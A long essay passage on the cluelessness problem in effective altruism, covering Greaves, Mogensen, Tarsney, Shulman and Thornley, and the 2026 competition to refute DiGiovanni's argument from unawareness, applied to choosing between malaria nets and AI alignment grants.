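Karnofsky nevertheless keeps working on AI safety and urges others to join. Doubt about the distant future applies to stopping as well as to continuing, so it is not by itself a reason to stop. If Open Philanthropy had turned OpenAI down in 2017, Karnofsky would not have joined its board and OpenAI might have created its for-profit company sooner, with consequences just as hard to predict. A donor needs a reason to think one option is worse than the other, and such reasons usually come from the details of the project.

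Looking at details will not catch every harm. Oliver recalled, though he was not certain, that Christiano had thought RLHF quite unlikely to matter as much commercially as it did with ChatGPT. But some harms are easy to foresee. In 2017 anyone could have asked whether $30 million in general support would speed up an organisation that spent most of its effort on advancing AI. The same question is less worrying for the Princeton benchmark grant, which paid for one piece of work that Open Philanthropy could inspect, while OpenAI was free to spend its grant on building more capable AI.

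## The cluelessness argument: comparing two charities by their effects on the far future

People who disagree about the OpenAI grant are mostly thinking of its effects over a decade or two, but every action keeps having effects long after that. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that these later effects are far larger than the ones people can foresee, so nobody knows which actions have the best consequences. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that an action's consequences alone make it right or wrong. His argument is also a problem for any donor who wants to do as much good as possible, whether they fund malaria nets or alignment research.

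### Why small actions have large effects

Many actions, even small ones, change who will exist. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) gives the example of someone who stops to help an old woman across the road. Both get home slightly later and delay other people by a few seconds along the way. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds probably means a different sperm fertilises the egg. A different child then grows up, does different things and has different descendants.

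Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a German priest who told a colleague that he had once saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler. If that is true, an act that any bystander would have praised contributed to millions of deaths. So did everything that led to Kühberger being there, including his parents' decision to have him. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* calls the foreseeable consequences of such actions "a drop in the ocean".

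Greaves argues that the number of people whose identity an action changes grows with each generation, so its remote effects need not die away as some philosophers have hoped. The good and bad effects also cancel out only partly, though others have hoped they would do so completely. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails, the total is typically about 8 away from zero after 100 tosses and about 80 away after 10,000. Similarly, the unforeseen effects of helping the old woman will almost certainly add up to something much larger than the help itself, and they are as likely to be bad as good.

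### Cancelling in expectation

Even so, she is worth helping. The passer-by has to decide before knowing the outcome, and so should compare expected values. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. If both have the same tiny probability, the dictator lowers the expected value of both actions by the same amount, and the only remaining difference is the help she receives. Todd (2021), in *Cluelessness*, makes the same point about saving a child, who might become the next Hitler but might also become the next Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist whose wheat saved huge numbers of people from hunger.

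Lenman had anticipated this reply. It relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The general principle leads to contradictions. Suppose you know only that a book's cover is a single colour. The probability that it is red is one half if you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but one tenth if you divide them into red and nine other colours.

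Greaves agrees that the general principle of indifference is false but thinks a restricted version must be true, since anyone who knows nothing about a coin would give heads a probability of one half. Mason (2004) argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* that without the principle, people would have to give up practical rationality altogether, whatever their ethical theory. In the old woman case, the reply works because the two stories about the dictator are exactly symmetrical.

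A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, adds that what matters doesn't depend on whether anyone can keep track of it. This defends consequentialism as a theory but doesn't help a donor choose between charities.

### Simple and complex cases

Greaves calls the old woman's case simple because we have no reason to expect the remote effects to be better rather than worse. In a complex case, we have some reasons to expect the remote effects of one action to be much better than those of another, different reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

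Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, whose nets save children's lives and so affect the size of the population. Each child who survives adds a person and may later have children, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now makes the population smaller. Some studies support that, while others find that births fall by less than one for each death prevented, which would make the population larger.

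Even if the donor knew how the population would change, they could not be sure whether the change was good. More people put more strain on farmland and wild species, but they also produce more inventions, and if their lives are happy, their existence may be good in itself. Foreign charities may also make governments less likely to build good health services of their own.

These considerations do not cancel out as the two stories about the dictator do. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few are not mirror images, so having both does not make the probability 50%. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. But the donor has a problem as long as some cases are complex, and alignment research is clearly one of them, because it may make AI safer and may also, for quite different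 reasons, bring powerful AI sooner.

### Imprecise credences

Some philosophers think a person in a complex case should not have a single probability. For example, an urn might hold 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red is one third, but the chance of drawing black could be anything from zero to two thirds, and choosing one number in that range would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

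A person with imprecise credences instead has a set of probability distributions, called a representor, containing every distribution that is reasonable given the evidence. Each distribution gives each action an expected value. Under the maximality rule, one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. The person may choose any action as long as no alternative is better in this sense.

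Suppose, with invented numbers, that a donor can spend $45,000 on nets, which would save 10 children, or on treats for sick children, whose value is roughly zero by comparison. Saving the children also changes the population, which in the long run is either as good as saving 100 more lives or as bad as losing 100. The treats have no such effect. The donor's beliefs are represented by a set of two probability distributions, called a representor.

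| Distribution | Chance that the long-run effect is good | Expected value of nets, in lives | Expected value of treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 60% | 10 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 30 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 40% | 10 + 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −10 | 0 |

Nets are better under the optimistic distribution and treats are better under the pessimistic one, so neither is better overall and the donor may choose either. This differs from a tie, in which saving one more child would make nets the better choice. Here, saving one more child raises the value of nets to 31 under the optimistic distribution and −9 under the pessimistic one, so the ranking still depends on the distribution.

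Greaves suspects that this is why such choices feel worse than a tie. In a tie, such as a donkey's choice between two equally good piles of hay, the chooser can simply pick one. She doubts that a rule permitting both actions explains the discomfort, and finds it more promising to say that there is no definite answer about which action is permissible.

### Malaria nets or a day as Batkid

Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, applied the maximality rule to a comparison most people would consider easy, between the Make-A-Wish Foundation and a charity that provides mosquito nets. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. In 2013 it arranged for Miles Scott, who had just finished treatment for leukaemia, to spend a day as Batman's assistant in San Francisco. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists covered. At GiveWell's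 2018 estimate of around $4,480 per life, the same money would have bought enough nets to save 23 young children. The philosopher Peter Singer uses examples like this to argue that people who want to do the most good should pay for the nets.

Mogensen replies that saving a life is better than granting a wish if everything else is equal, but that everything else is not equal here. Nets may affect population, economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention, and each of these could slightly change the risk of human extinction. Nick Bostrom has estimated that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because so many people could live in the future. On that estimate, if the nets raised the risk by about two in a quadrillion, the harm would outweigh the 23 lives.

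Nobody can rule out a rise or fall that small. Mogensen therefore thinks a reasonable representor contains at least one distribution that favours Make-A-Wish. If so, a donor who follows the maximality rule and cares only about doing the most good has no grounds to prefer either charity. He expects the same result for GiveWell's other top charities. He also doubts that donors can avoid this problem by funding work on extinction risks such as AI, because there is no good evidence that this work achieves its ultimate aim.

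The argument is weaker when the donor has more than two options. Suppose Make-A-Wish does better under one distribution because population growth is very harmful under that distribution. A family planning charity would probably do better still. A stricter rule, which permits an action only if it is the best option under at least one distribution, might then exclude Make-A-Wish. Mogensen accepts this but is not sure that any family planning programme is reliable enough and free enough of side effects of its own.

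He admits that he cannot prove that anyone's credences should be so spread out, and that he relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to think that nets are the better choice, but he knows of no decision theory that supports this and accounts for the far future without understating how uncertain it is.

### One best guess, or a rule of thumb

A donor can reject imprecise credences and use a single probability, as standard decision theory requires. In the example with the 10 children, a best guess of 50% gives nets an expected value of +10, so the donor should buy them.

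The philosopher Adam Elga argues for using a single probability rather than a range. Suppose someone's credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 30% to 70%. A friend offers one bet that pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains, and another that pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet the maximality rule allows the person to refuse both, because each bet loses money on average under some probability in that range. Someone with a single probability would always accept at least one, since the first bet is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%.

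Mogensen grants that this counts against the rule but thinks the alternatives have faults at least as bad. Under one alternative, people judge every option by its lowest expected value, which seems far too pessimistic to be a requirement of reason.

Settling on a single probability always produces an answer, but as with Karnofsky's odds of 51 to 49, a tiny change can reverse it. If the long-run effect were 10,000 lives in either direction, a best guess of 50% that it is good would favour nets, and one of 49.9% would favour treats. Donors may also not have thought of some of the consequences, a further difficulty raised in the later argument from unawareness.

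Another option is to stop calculating. Greaves points out that choosing a job, having a child and going to war all meet her conditions for a complex case, yet most people make such decisions sensibly and without despair, so perhaps donors worry too much. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, discusses relying on heuristics instead of a full calculation. One such heuristic, "Save lives where it is cheap to do so", has a good record.

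But that record covers decades, so it is evidence about the far future only if changes that help people for decades also tend to help their distant descendants. This is plausible, because healthy and educated societies may cope better with later dangers, but humanity has only one history to test this against, and alignment donors lack even a record covering decades.

### How long an effect lasts

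Longtermism is the view that what people should do depends mainly on how their actions affect the very distant future. Those effects matter less if they fade over time, and Tarsney models this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He compares spending $1 million on public health, which buys about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending $1 million on research into preventing extinction.

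The research raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by some amount p. That advantage lasts until something wipes it out. If humanity survives, a later catastrophe may destroy it anyway, and if it doesn't, another intelligent species may eventually take its place. When such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). If people never leave the solar system, the value of the research is

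p × v × ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt

Here v is the value of civilisation per year, which Tarsney sets at 6 billion years of healthy life, and T is the time until the Sun may make the Earth uninhabitable, which is 500 million years.

He chose a deliberately low figure for p. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in a thousand years. If all that work could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. That equals $5 quadrillion per basis point, about a billion times the price Neyman estimated for donations to Alex Bores.

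Even at that price, the research beats public health if its advantage lasts long enough. If humanity stays near the Earth, events that wipe out the advantage must occur less than once in about 83 million years (r below 0.000000012), which seems too optimistic. If people settle other stars, far more lives are at stake, and such events need only be rarer than once in about 7,400 years (r below 0.000135).

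Tarsney then accounted for uncertainty about which of these futures will happen. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that such events occur no more than once in a million years. The research then has at least 47 times the expected value of public health. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility, and Tarsney worries that this takes expected value too far, as in Pascal's mugging.

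Tarsney's model addresses the objection that the far future is too unpredictable to matter, but it does not address Mogensen's argument, because it assumes precise probabilities and a positive p. If the donor's representor also contains a distribution in which the research makes extinction slightly more likely, a longer-lasting effect also increases the possible harm.

The case for buying nets is stronger if the fading is fast. If the wiping-out events occurred once in a thousand years on average, civilisation after the next thousand years would be worth about 6 billion × 1,000 = 6 trillion years of healthy life. A million dollars of health programmes would have to lower the chance of survival by nearly two in a billion to undo the 10,000 years of healthy life they provide. A donor might reasonably feel sure the effect is smaller. But the donor also has to be sure that the fading is fast,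 and the model leaves out everything that happens in the next thousand years, which is the period most of the arguments about population concern.

### Counting only people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley give a different kind of reply. They argue that governments should spend much more on preventing disasters even if future generations do not matter.

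Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They put an American's chance of dying in one within ten years at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

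They then consider a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

- This would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- US agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. At the transport department's lowest figure, $7 million per life saved, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
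- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7% of its value for each year of delay, it is worth $646 billion today.

Americans who are already alive would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, a benefit worth $517 billion. The package therefore passes an ordinary cost-benefit test without counting benefits to foreigners or future generations.

Leaving the far future out of the comparison avoids cluelessness and much of the other trouble with longtermist arguments. Nobody has to decide whether it is bad if future people never exist, or base a decision on a tiny chance of settling other star systems. Nor do living people have to make enormous sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Ignoring later effects is reasonable for a government acting on behalf of its citizens, but a donor who wants the best consequences overall would still have to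 explain why those effects do not count.

The argument still depends on an estimate of how much the spending would lower the risk. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and judge whether the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better guess than 0.1, but both numbers are judgements. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, lowering the risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion to the United States, so the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.15 basis points. It would not pay for itself if the work sped up dangerous AI enough to cancel the benefit.

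Private donors face a harder test because they can save lives for much less than $7 million. If the package works as assumed, it saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide at $80,000 each, while bed nets save a life for about $4,500. A one-basis-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people saves 500,000 lives in expectation, and saving that many with nets would cost $2.25 billion. A donor who counts only the lives of people alive today should therefore choose an alignment grant over nets if it lowers the risk for less than $2.25 billion per basis point.

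## The 2026 competition to refute the argument from unawareness

A donor who counts only people alive today can compare an alignment grant with malaria nets, but one who also cares about later generations still has to consider the far future. Greaves and Mogensen worried about effects that people have thought of, such as changes in population. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has been a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks that effects nobody has thought of, or that people can picture only vaguely, are a worse problem. He calls this condition unawareness. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), the third post in a series, he argues that people cannot compare strategies by their total consequences. In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition to refute this argument.

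### The three premises

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026) starts with a standard for preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, meaning because of its total consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. A donor with such a preference needs a reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. A rule of thumb such as saving lives where it is cheap isn't enough without some reason to think that it improves the total. Critics reply that some actions are obviously better than others. DiGiovanni answers that nobody can simply see which action has the better total consequences, because that judgement requires adding up an enormous number of them.

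The second premise is that people have no such reason if they understand the consequences too crudely. A gambler betting on a die can list the six results and say what each is worth, but someone funding alignment research can list only broad groups of outcomes, such as "AI takes over" and "people stay in control". Each group contains worlds of very different value. People in control, for example, might build a happy civilisation or a permanent tyranny.

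Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average value of the takeover worlds could reasonably be anything from −50 to 30, and that of the worlds where people stay in control anything from −20 to 100. A grant moves one basis point of probability from takeover to control. Its value then lies between

(−20 − 30) × 0.0001 = −0.005 and (100 + 50) × 0.0001 = 0.015

A donor could choose averages in the middle of each range and conclude that the grant is good. DiGiovanni objects that the evidence does not favour those averages over others that would make the grant bad. If a donor were sure that people would use the future better than the AI would, they could tell whether the grant was good or bad without knowing how good or bad either future would be. But the grant could also have side effects, and some outcomes belong to neither group because nobody has conceived of them.

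The third premise is that everybody's understanding of every pair of actions is this crude. If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation, like the two stories about the dictator. DiGiovanni thinks they would cancel out only if they were exactly symmetrical, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. For example, people may be more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting, so the effects they know about may be a biased sample. A reader, Robi Rahman, thought that anyone who knows which way a sample is biased can correct for it. DiGiovanni replied that the reasons point in different directions and it is unclear how to weigh them.

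In *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026), a public question session held before the competition, a reader posted a sharper version of the objection on behalf of the AI system Claude. Somebody draws a coin with a grey side and a black side from an urn. For every coin in the urn that favours grey, another favours black equally strongly. The chance of grey should be exactly one half, even though nobody knows how this coin is biased. The reader asked why unknown effects should be different. DiGiovanni accepted the answer for the coin, but said that people can have general reasons to expect an asymmetry among unknown effects without being aware of any particular effect. The reader then asked whether such reasons could shift the expected balance of effects only by a limited amount. This objection seems promising, because a donor could then still act on a known benefit larger than that amount.

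### Does forecasting skill carry over?

DiGiovanni does not claim that people are clueless about everyday goals. Someone eating a sandwich can ignore unknown dangers because people understand roughly what food does and have eaten many sandwiches. He thinks donors trying to improve the far future have neither a comparable understanding nor a comparable record.

Gregory Lewis, a critic of the argument from unawareness, points out that good forecasters beat chance on difficult political questions without tracing every cause. He argues that similar thinking should give better-than-chance guesses about which actions do more good. A donor whose guesses are right even slightly more often than not should follow them.

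DiGiovanni has several reasons to doubt that the skill carries over. A donor has to predict how a new kind of intelligence will develop and what civilisations elsewhere in the universe will do, whereas a forecast of when a war will end depends on people behaving in fairly familiar ways. The donor also has to estimate a tiny difference, such as the chance that one grant prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. DiGiovanni knows of no evidence that anyone can predict such rare effects precisely. And forecasters with excellent records disagree about the risk from AI by several orders of magnitude, even after long debates. Open Philanthropy staff's forecasts about grant milestones would not reassure him, since few of them looked even four years ahead.

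He also does not accept that guesses about the far future must be at least slightly better than chance. They might correlate a little with the truth, but they might also correlate with whatever makes a story vivid or flattering. Donors cannot observe far-future results, so they cannot check whether the guesses are right 51% or 49% of the time.

During the question session, Ben West asked what kind of theory would end cluelessness, and whether a theory of movements that try to shape powerful technologies would do so if it were as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni suspected that people would still be clueless, though he found it hard to say without knowing what such a theory would look like. He thought that enough information about the universe and good enough modelling would in principle end cluelessness, even if nobody ever observed the far future. The theory would have to capture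 a vast web of causes and still be simple enough to use. He thought sufficiently advanced AI might manage this, but he wasn't sure.

DiGiovanni is right that success at predicting elections or wars does not show that anyone can predict the value of the far future, but nobody has shown that forecasting skill disappears over that span either. One participant complained that bad short-term forecasts would have counted in favour of the argument, while good ones apparently don't count against it.

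DiGiovanni's summary suggests research that could help. Forecasters could test methods in fields where discoveries have often overturned people's thinking and in fields where they seldom have, to see which methods stay accurate as such upsets become more common. The results would show how quickly accuracy declines, but a donor would still have to extrapolate to a future unlike any of the fields tested.

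### Ben West asks for a clear reversal

DiGiovanni supports the third premise partly with history. He thinks people trying to do good on a large scale keep discovering considerations that reverse whether their work seems helpful or harmful overall, so they should expect to discover more. For example, early warnings about AI may have encouraged people to found the companies now racing to build it.

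West asked for the clearest case in which people had been confident that something was good and a new consideration made them confident that it was bad. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns to eat less beef. Some people switch to eating smaller animals, and it takes many more of those to provide the same amount of meat. He also thought West's test was too strict, because a move from "uncertain, but probably good" to "uncertain, but probably bad" is some evidence that the first judgement was fragile.

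West replied that people had known about these risks for years. He remembered reading about the problem with smaller animals in a 2007 essay. Nick Bostrom had named the danger of drawing attention to a harmful idea in 2011, and in 2015 somebody had told West that MIRI did more harm than good for this reason. West concluded that people had misjudged these risks rather than been unaware of them. He also noticed that conversations at effective altruism conferences mostly repeated those from 2016 with more precision, and raised few new considerations that overturned earlier thinking.

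DiGiovanni answered that people had known about many of these risks only in a crude form, and had given them too little weight because they had not pictured the particular chain of events that would lead to harm. He counts this as unawareness too.

The history of AI safety seems closer to West's description. Karnofsky warned in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's work might increase the risk from AI, five years before his own foundation funded OpenAI. Examples of unawareness are easy to find if the term covers every known risk that somebody underestimated, but such examples are little evidence about effects that nobody has imagined. West's point is still little comfort to a donor, because people who know all the main arguments about the OpenAI grant disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

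Another reader thought the effective altruism movement was too young to provide a fair test, and suggested looking back a thousand years. Alchemists searching for eternal life developed gunpowder, and they could hardly have imagined modern war. West found such stories less persuasive than they first appear, because studies of how long historical effects last generally find weaker effects than one might expect. He agreed that reversals could still happen even if few have happened so far.

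### The competition and its judges

PhilEvents' *CFP*, the call for entries, allowed entrants to attack a premise, argue that the conclusion does not follow, or accept the conclusion and explain what an altruist should do anyway. Macroscopic Ventures, one of the larger funders of AI safety, paid for the prizes. Ordinary prizes were $1,000 to $2,500, and a decisive critique or a genuinely original solution could win up to $50,000.

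The three judges were DiGiovanni himself, Andreas Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, who now works at Macroscopic. Aldred and Tremlett announced in *Results* (2026) on 29 August that the competition had received 76 entries. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but said their minds had "not been significantly changed", so they withheld the $50,000 prize, which remains open.

The judges' verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. One judge wrote the argument, another had defended a similar view since 2019, and Clifton had left a job partly because of it. They were well placed to notice when an essay had misunderstood the argument, but a less committed panel might have been easier to persuade. Their specific objections are more useful than the verdict because readers can assess those objections themselves.

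One entry, *The Learning Trap*, used simulated agents to test whether those that act on precise best guesses do better than those that treat many options as incomparable. DiGiovanni granted that an agent with enough time would benefit from exploring and then using what it had learned. But he objected that nobody knows how much time humanity has, and that exploring might do harm in the meantime.

### Saving one life for certain

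First prize went to Elliott Thornley, who had earlier argued alongside Carl Shulman that governments should spend more to prevent catastrophes. Thornley accepts for the sake of argument that beliefs can be imprecise, and shows that some actions are still better than others.

Suppose a donor has no idea whether some claim, X, is true. The donor's representor includes probabilities for X from under 1% to over 99%. The donor can choose an action that saves 100 people if X is true, one that saves 100 people if X is false, or one that saves one person for certain. The table shows the expected number of lives saved.

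| Option | X has a 0.5% chance | X has a 50% chance | X has a 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 0.5 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Save 100 if X is false | 99.5 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Save 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to choose between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Each bet is worse than saving one person under some distributions. The maximality rule requires all the distributions to agree, so it ranks neither bet above saving one person. Yet saving one person is never the best option, and the coin toss is better than saving one person under every distribution. The donor is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss, which contradicts DiGiovanni's conclusion.

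More generally, under standard assumptions, if an action is not the best under any distribution, some random mixture of other actions beats it under all of them. Thornley therefore recommends choosing an action that is the single best option under at least one distribution. An easy way to find such an action is to maximise expected value using best-guess probabilities, which Thornley says leads "almost back to where we began".

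It is harder to show that a real action is never the best. Thornley's example was giving $5 to Make-A-Wish, because nobody could work out by thought alone that $5 is better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three amounts might be equally good, so $5 could still be among the best. Thornley conceded that the test cannot rule out actions.

Clifton called the argument "really neat" but thought that being best under one distribution was very thin support for an option. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one distribution and terrible under another that favours campaigning for a pause. He did not want such weak support to override other moral considerations. He was also uneasy about preferring the coin toss, because once the coin has landed, the donor is left with a single bet that they do not prefer to saving one person.

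If half the money saves half as many people, the donor can avoid that problem by splitting the money between the two bets, which saves 50 people whether X is true or false. But it is difficult to find two real grants whose unknown effects offset each other. If an alignment grant might backfire in ways nobody has imagined, nobody knows which other grant would compensate for it.

### Preferences that come in degrees

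Magnus Vinding shared second place with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), an essay against the maximality rule. He entered under a pseudonym because he had previously interacted with all three judges. He objects that under the rule, a single probability distribution can block a preference that all the others support. For example, if an action might prevent a group from being tortured for life, but its expected effect under one distribution is an extra nanosecond of torture, the rule permits doing nothing.

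Vinding thinks one action can be better than another to some degree. One of his formulas takes the range of expected values for each action, subtracts one midpoint from the other and divides by the sum of the half-widths. If A ranges from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5, and each half-width is 50.5:

(49.5 + 49.5) ÷ (50.5 + 50.5) = 0.98

The maximality rule ranks neither action above the other, but on Vinding's scale, where 1 is a full preference, A is better to a degree of 0.98. In the earlier example of nets and treats for sick children, the nets were worth between −10 and 30 lives and the treats nothing. The range for nets has a midpoint of 10 and a half-width of 20, so nets are better to a degree of 10/20, or 0.5.

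The judges raised different problems. To Mogensen, whether one action is better than another sounded like a yes-or-no question, and he was unsure what a degree of betterness would mean. Clifton noted that adding the same background event to both actions can reverse their order. Vinding gave an example in which A ranges from −1 to 1 and B from −2 to 0. The background event is bad under the distribution where A does best and good under the one where B does worst, so adding it to both actions swaps the two ranges. He thought this might be acceptable, and less strange than permitting torture because of a nanosecond.

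DiGiovanni's objection is the most serious for a donor. He doubts that anyone can say whether the best case for an action is larger than the worst case. If the pessimistic value for nets were −50 instead of −10, the degree would fall from 0.5 to −0.25, and the treats would be better. Vinding replied that a donor does not need precise endpoints to see that the reasons for the best strategies are stronger than those against them. This is plausible for saving a drowning child, but the reasons for and against an alignment grant are much harder to compare.

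### Setting aside the effects one is clueless about

A more familiar response is to ignore effects that nobody can judge and decide based on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal theory and illustrates it with Mogensen's choice between bed nets and Make-A-Wish, using invented values.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child hoping for a wish | Future if resources run out | Future if they do not |
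|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor funds the wish, and between 30% and 80% if the donor buys nets, because saving lives may increase the population. The wish therefore has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. Nets are worth between 10 − 80 + 10 = −60 and 10 − 30 + 35 = 15, so neither donation is clearly better. Only the future effects make the comparison unclear. Without them, nets are worth 10 and the wish is worth 1, so the donor should buy nets.

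The theory has two versions, which differ when several people are affected. Suppose option A gives 1 unit of welfare to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Carl, depending on an event whose probability nobody can judge. Option B gives Ann nothing and 20 to whichever man would get nothing under A. Ann is certainly better off with A, but the comparison is unclear for Bob and for Carl.

In "bottom-up" bracketing, we compare A and B for each person separately, set Bob and Carl aside, and choose A for Ann's sake. But B always produces a total of 20, and A only 11. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer "top-down" bracketing, in which we look for the largest groups of people for which the comparison is clear. Here it is clear for all three people together, so we choose B.

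The other second-place essay, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends choosing A. It argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint if the donor chooses B, while neither Bob nor Carl has a clear complaint about either choice. Dividing the effects by person also answers DiGiovanni's earlier worry that a donor could get any desired answer by choosing which effects to group together.

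Mogensen replied that the result depends on how one identifies people. If "Twiggy" names whoever would receive 20 under option B, then Twiggy is certainly worse off under A, so somebody has a complaint. DiGiovanni was more sympathetic to the bottom-up version than before, but doubted that it would help with real donations. Nets seem to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we would still have to weigh these effects against each other after setting aside the unclear cases.

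It is also hard to say whether an action is better for someone who will exist only if the donor takes it. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the effects by region of space and time rather than by person. This makes it easier to separate the next few decades from the far future, but it gives up the idea that reasons come from particular people, which was the main attraction of the bottom-up version.

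### Why Clifton resigned

Clifton had already acted on such doubts. Until January 2025 he ran the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent s-risks, or futures with suffering on an enormous scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he wrote that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that nobody knows whether work meant to reduce such suffering reduces or increases it in expectation, so he no longer thought it made sense for him to lead the organisation. He had considered this work the most important thing in the world for six years, and he wrote that he gave up his hope for it "with no small sense of loss".

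He moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, a funder, to lead its animal welfare grants and help with its AI grants. He thought his moral views as a whole were more likely to support animal welfare work, but that cluelessness might undermine this too. He also continued to support colleagues working on s-risks.

The other researchers on conceptual questions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, including DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and agreed that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, but they remained convinced that the work should continue. Later that year the Center sought another $400,000 for its 2026 budget.

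Clifton and his successors had worked together and knew the same arguments, yet they drew opposite conclusions, so facts alone are unlikely to settle the matter. They seem to disagree about how much a person has to know before acting on a best guess.

### Nets or alignment research?

*A case for ignoring unawareness*, a shortlisted essay by Toby Crisford, takes seriously the idea that a donor could ignore the argument. If the argument is right, no action is impartially better than any other, so the donor loses nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni replies that people have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, and that a donor who pretends the argument is wrong may neglect them. He also thinks it matters why the argument is wrong, because different mistakes in it would favour different causes.

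| View | What a donor should do |
|---|---|
| DiGiovanni is right | Total consequences favour neither nets nor alignment research. Choose for other reasons, such as compassion for children at risk now |
| People should act on their best guess | Choose whichever has the higher expected value, including speculative effects on the far future |
| Thornley's rule | Choose either, if it is the single best option under some distribution. In practice, follow the best guess |
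| Vinding's degrees | Spread money in proportion to how well justified each option is. Put much of it into improving the estimates and building up money and skills for later |
| Bracketing | Choose nets, if the effects of alignment research are too unclear to count |

Acting on a best guess will often favour alignment research, because so many future lives may be at stake. But as with Karnofsky's odds, a small change in the estimated chance of harm can reverse that conclusion. DiGiovanni argues that Vinding's advice does not avoid the problem either, because money and skilled people can do harm as well as good, and building up either may have large unintended effects.

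Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours causes with near-term benefits, which would normally mean nets. But if AI could kill people who are alive today, a donor who is confident that a grant lowers that risk can count the benefit to them without considering the far future. By the calculation in the previous section, the grant then beats nets if it costs less than $2.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. If the grant might equally bring dangerous AI sooner, its effect on people alive today is also unclear, so bracketing sets that effect aside and favours nets.
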